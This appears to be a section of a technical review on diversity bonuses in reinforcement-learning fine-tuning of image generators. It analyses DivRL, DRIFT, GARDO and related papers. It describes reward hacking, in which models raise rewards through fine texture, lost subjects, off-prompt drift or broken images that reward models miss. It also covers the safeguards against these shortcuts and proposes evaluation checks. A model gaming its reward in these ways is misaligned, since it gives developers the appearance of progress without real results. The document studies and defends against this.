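A diversity bonus rewards distance between embeddings. A model can create that distance by producing new poses, but also by varying colour or texture, adding noise, drawing broken images or drifting away from the prompt. Experiments have documented some of these shortcuts, while others are only predictions.

| Shortcut | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fine texture | Documented in DivRL |
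| Losing the requested subject | Documented in DivRL |
| Drifting off the prompt | Documented for music, rewritten prompts and guided sampling |
| Noise and broken images | Predicted in the DRIFT and GARDO papers |
| New colours on the same composition | Predicted from how encoders work |

The third row rests on the earlier results for DRAGON, DPP-GRPO and Vendi-score guidance, none of which fine-tunes an image generator.

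A defect raises the diversity bonus only if it differs from image to image, so a model would have to spoil its images in different ways to exploit the bonus. If every picture in a group has the same oily sheen, the sheen adds almost nothing to the distances between them. When He and colleagues used GRPO without a bonus to train a model on text accuracy, it produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds, yet measured diversity fell from 21.84 to 18.15.

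### DivRL: rewarding a change of layout

The clearest documented case is *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies subject-driven generation. The user supplies a photograph of a subject, such as a particular dog or bicycle, and a prompt describing a new scene. Generators often copy the subject's pose and viewpoint from the photograph along with its appearance. *DivRL* fine-tunes one such generator, FLUX.1 Kontext, to change the layout while keeping the subject recognisable.

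Its diversity reward is the negative self-similarity measure, or nSSM:

1. A feature extractor called MTG divides each image into a grid of 48 × 48 patches and gives every patch a vector describing its appearance.
2. For each image separately, the method calculates the similarity between every pair of patches. This produces a matrix M that shows which parts of the image look alike.
3. The reward compares the generated image's matrix with the reference photograph's:

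nSSM = 1 − correlation( M_ref, M_gen )

For example, suppose the reference has four patches, two showing a dog and two showing grass, and the vectors for dog and grass are orthogonal.

| Generated image | nSSM |
|---|---|
| Dog in the same two patches | 0 |
| Cat in the same two patches | 0 |
| Dog in one old patch and one new patch | 1 |
| Dog in the same two patches, with an unrelated texture on every patch | 0.42 |

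Replacing the dog with a cat earns nothing, because the arrangement is the same. Moving the dog earns the most. But the last image also earns a substantial reward even though the dog has not moved, because the textures make patches that used to match look different. (The calculation assumes textures strong enough to make all four patches orthogonal.)

The nSSM reward compares each image with the photograph, not with the other images generated for the same prompt. GRPO can therefore use it without any of the credit problems of a bonus that depends on those other images, but nothing in the reward prevents the model from producing the same new pose every time. If the photograph shows a front view, eight identical side views can all earn the same high reward. Wang and colleagues show sample images in which different seeds give different poses, but their main results do not measure the distance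 between images generated for the same prompt.

### Texture artefacts and lost subjects

When Wang and colleagues calculated nSSM on the full 48 × 48 grid during training, the generator began to add fine, high-frequency patterns to its images. They suspect it raised the reward through texture rather than meaningful changes in structure, as in the last row of the example.

To fix this, they averaged the vectors in each 2 × 2 block of patches, which reduced the grid to 24 × 24. Suppose each patch vector consists of equal parts shared content and random texture. Two patches of the same dog then have a similarity of 0.5. Averaging four patches leaves the content unchanged but cuts the texture's variance to a quarter, so the similarity between two blocks rises to 0.8. Fine texture therefore has much less influence on the reward. Averaging would not remove a pattern coarse enough to fill a whole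 block.

Sample images look cleaner with the smaller grid, although the researchers did not count artefacts. FLUX.1 Kontext produces some fine noise on the subject even before reward fine-tuning, so the diversity reward is not the only source of this noise.

The second problem appeared when nSSM was the only reward. As training went on, more images failed to show the right subject. An unrelated picture can get a high nSSM because its layout is also unrelated.

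To prevent this, DivRL adds an identity score called VSM. It finds patches in the two images that show the same part of the subject, then calculates the share of them that also look alike. After 3,200 training steps on nSSM alone, another 3,200 steps use a gated reward:

- If VSM is at least 0.5, the reward is nSSM.
- If VSM is below 0.5, the reward is nSSM − 5·(0.5 − VSM)².

An image with a VSM of 0.45 loses about 0.01, whereas one with a VSM of 0.1 loses 0.8. Above the threshold, a closer likeness doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't push the model to copy the photograph more exactly. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two scores with fixed weights, but no choice of weights improved both the share of images that kept the subject and the diversity among those images. The gate improved both.

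### Did the layouts really change?

The evaluation used 150 subjects or styles with nine prompts each. In the table, DINO-nSSM applies the same formula to features from DINOv2, which was not used in this training. Outline overlap compares the subject's silhouette with the one in the photograph after scaling both to the same size, so a lower number means the shapes differ more.

| Model | Prompt agreement | Identity (VSM) | nSSM | DINO-nSSM | Outline overlap |
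|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.283 | 0.605 | 0.659 | 0.433 | 0.694 |
| Identity reward only | 0.278 | 0.688 | 0.608 | 0.383 | 0.757 |
| Diversity reward only | 0.287 | 0.562 | 0.704 | 0.489 | 0.634 |
| Both, with the gate | 0.279 | 0.614 | 0.689 | 0.453 | 0.694 |

Training on identity alone made the generator copy the photograph more closely, as its higher outline overlap shows. Training on diversity alone changed the outlines most, but some of that change may have come from drawing a different subject. Prompt agreement for these images rose slightly, so they drifted from the photograph but not from the text.

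The combined version improved identity and both layout scores, but its outline overlap was the same as the base model's. The subject could still have changed within its outline, for instance by turning its head. Texture could also explain part of the gain in nSSM, because the evaluation again used the full 48 × 48 grid, where fine patterns can raise the score. PaCo-RL, a version of the same generator that other researchers trained for consistency, had an outline overlap of 0.683 without any diversity reward.

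In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of the identity penalty from 5 to 0.5, and nSSM rose to 0.724, higher than in any version in the table. But outline overlap also rose, to 0.727, so the silhouettes matched the photograph more closely than the base model's did. The layout measure can therefore rise sharply without the outlines becoming more varied.

Switching encoders did not remove the discrepancy. A version trained with DINOv2 features instead of MTG's reached an MTG-based nSSM of 0.698, so the gain carried over to features outside the reward. Its outline overlap was 0.693, almost exactly the base model's, which shows that layouts can differ in the features of two encoders without differing on a simpler measure of shape.

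The gate also needs careful tuning. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the identity score to 0.570, and raising the penalty weight from 5 to 50 lowered it to 0.580, both below the base model's 0.605. Wang and colleagues attribute the second result to very large gradients from penalised images, but this explanation is incomplete because GRPO's normalisation limits the size of any image's advantage. They also acknowledge that nSSM mostly reflects pose and viewpoint and may miss other changes in composition.

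### Broken images that reward models accept

Most methods rely on the quality reward to stop a diversity bonus from favouring broken images, but this protection can be unreliable. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens, with rewards based on human preference, detection of the requested objects and how well the image matched the prompt. Artefacts appeared under every reward they tried, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

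They then collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one containing artefacts for the same prompt, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

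HPSv2, one of the two rewards in the DRIFT experiments, did little better than guessing. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, because a deformed racket can still be recognisable as a racket.

Hong and colleagues did not use a diversity bonus, but their results reveal a weakness in GARDO's safeguard, which applies the distance multipliers only to above-average images. Suppose a broken image and an ordinary front view both have an advantage of +0.5 because the reward model misses the defect. A multiplier of 0.3 for the broken image and 0.02 for the front view reduces their advantages to 0.15 and 0.01, so the broken image is encouraged 15 times as strongly.

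GARDO's selective KL penalty may not catch the problem either, because it relies partly on the aesthetics predictor, which scored the flawed image higher in 118 of the 202 pairs.

ArtifactReward, the paper's remedy, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. Adding it to HPSv2 during training raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. It could be useful alongside a diversity bonus because it penalises the defects that other rewards miss.

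### What each safeguard can catch

The safeguards address different failures, and researchers have tested some much more directly than others.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT's cap on the bonus | Extreme outliers | Mainly made training more stable | Differences below the cap |
| GARDO's bonus for above-average images only | Strange, low-scoring images | No separate test of this rule in the main results | Defects that the reward model misses |
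| DPP-GRPO's relevance reward | Drift off the prompt | Agreement was lower without it | Copies of the user's prompt |
| Density scaling's minimum prompt agreement | Broken or irrelevant images | Average agreement ended close to the minimum | Images just above the minimum |
| DivRL's identity gate | Loss of the subject | Identity recovered | Texture that leaves the subject recognisable |
| DivRL's averaging of patches | Fine texture | Cleaner sample images | Coarser patterns |

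With the density-scaling threshold, average agreement fell almost to the minimum in one experiment. DivRL sets its threshold at 0.5, and the trained model's average identity score was 0.614. A threshold sets the lowest acceptable value but doesn't determine how far above it the model ends up, so a developer also has to check the average.

None of these safeguards reliably stops a model from generating the same good picture in several colour schemes, because each version can score well, match the prompt, show the right subject and stay below a cap on distance. The encoder has to prevent this by giving colour little weight, so the choice of encoder matters even when a method has other safeguards.

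### Is DRIFT's added variety structural?

In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues say that the method's extra variety is structural and compositional, and "not limited to superficial texture or color changes". This would answer the main objection to a distance-based bonus, but the direct evidence for this claim is a set of sample images.

In those samples, models trained with other methods repeat the same breeds, poses and backgrounds, while DRIFT's images vary more. One figure shows images for the prompt "Rat" as the researchers add DRIFT's components one at a time. Using the same seeds for every version makes the comparison fairer, but the figure shows ten selected images per version. Liu and colleagues do not report a count of poses or viewpoints over all the generated images.

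The numerical results give the claim limited support. DRIFT improved both CLIP and DreamSim diversity, and CLIP should respond more to a change of subject or setting than to a slight colour shift. But neither score separates pose from breed, background or lighting. If a model draws a terrier, a poodle and a beagle in the same pose, a distance score may rise sharply. The new breeds are real variety, but they don't help someone who wanted different viewpoints.

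The prompt noise in DRIFT is a better reason to expect compositional change, because it is strongest while the composition forms and stops before the final details. But the diversity bonus also trains later steps, up to the 14th of 16 denoising steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the model has ample opportunity to learn differences in colour and texture. DRIFT probably produces some compositional variety, but its experiments do not show how much of the measured gain comes from composition.

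DiverseGRPO's claim rests on similar evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the baseline, when prompted for a cute young woman, repeats nearly the same expression and viewpoint. They call their own method's images "diverse stylistic interpretations", so it is unclear how much the composition changes. The side-view elephant is better evidence of a new viewpoint, but it is only one example.

The DiverseGRPO paper also reports SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions in two images. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, similarity to the base model's images was 0.214 for DiverseGRPO and 0.170 for the baseline, which suggests that more of the original layouts survived. However, SSIM also responds to lighting, and the restraint on early denoising steps may explain the improvement even without the bonus.

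### Tests that separate composition from style

Scoring different aspects of an image separately would be one useful step. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called DivGenBench, which has 800 prompts for each of four aspects: identity, artistic style, layout and tone. The measurement tools include a face-recognition model and an object detector.

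The table compares FLUX.1-dev with versions trained on HPS-v2.1. Higher scores mean more variety except in the identity column, where lower is better.

| Model | Layout | Style | Tone | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.563 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| D²-Align | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.251 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.488 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.348 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.389 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.391 |

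Flow-GRPO's layout score fell by 31%, its tone score by 59% and its style score by 75%. A single diversity score can leave out much of this information, although the scales differ, so the percentages do not prove that layout declined least. D²-Align does better on all four aspects without a diversity bonus. It learns a correction to the reward model's prompt embedding that is meant to offset the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward glossy images.

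DivGenBench does not measure variety within a prompt. Its prompts explicitly request different faces, styles or layouts, so a model that always produced the same picture for a given prompt could still score well. Chen and colleagues also did not test any model trained with a diversity bonus. Their separate measurements would be more useful for this question if they covered many images generated from one ordinary prompt, such as "a dog in a park".

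For that prompt, people could sort the images once by viewpoint, once by pose and once by layout, without knowing which method made them. Broken images would go in a separate pile. The effective number of viewpoints is the exponential of the entropy of the pile sizes. It is 1 for 16 front views in 16 colour schemes, 1.46 for 14 front views and 2 side views, and 2 for an even split between front and side views.

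A vision-language model could sort thousands of images in the same way, but its mistakes would create false variety. Suppose all the images are front views and the model wrongly labels 10% of them as side views. The effective number of viewpoints would be 1.38 instead of 1. Researchers would need to compare a sample of the labels with human judgements and check that the error rate is similar for every method.

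Among published work, Multi-Axis Max@K comes closest to testing a fine-tuned image generator for real variety. It used a classifier that played no part in training to count the racial categories in each set of portraits, and found a small increase. T-DIG and DPP-GRPO have human ratings of variety, but they change prompts rather than the generator. DRIFT, DiverseGRPO and GARDO have no published count of poses, viewpoints and layouts by people or by a vision-language model.

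An easier check would be to convert the images to greyscale, blur them slightly and measure diversity again. If a method's advantage disappeared, it probably came from colour or fine texture. Researchers could also apply random colour changes to copies of one image and see how much the score rises. That would show how much diversity a model could appear to gain without changing the composition. Neither check would catch broken images, so researchers would also need to measure artefacts.

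### When measured diversity exceeds the base model's

GARDO's images were more varied than the base model's, as measured by DINOv3 distance. This could be a real improvement, because the base model may be able to produce a composition but rarely do so. Suppose 90% of its images are front views and 10% are side views, with a distance of 1 between the two views and 0 within each. Two random images then have an average distance of 0.18. If training makes the views equally common, the average rises to 0.5, even though the model produces no new compositions.

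The model may also learn to draw something that the base model hardly ever could. He and colleagues argue that GARDO does this, and its improvement at drawing ten objects shows that reward fine-tuning can extend what a generator does. But greater distance between images can also come from new colour schemes or broken images. GARDO scores lower than the base model on HPSv3, which is a reason for caution, though the score does not identify the cause.

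Recall helps tell these possibilities apart, because rebalancing existing compositions should leave most of the base model's range covered. CADS scored above the base model on distance but had clearly lower recall. Precision, the reverse measure, would give the share of the tuned model's images that fall within the base model's range. High recall and high precision would suggest rebalancing. Low precision would mean many images are new, and people would have to look at them to decide whether they are useful compositions or mistakes.
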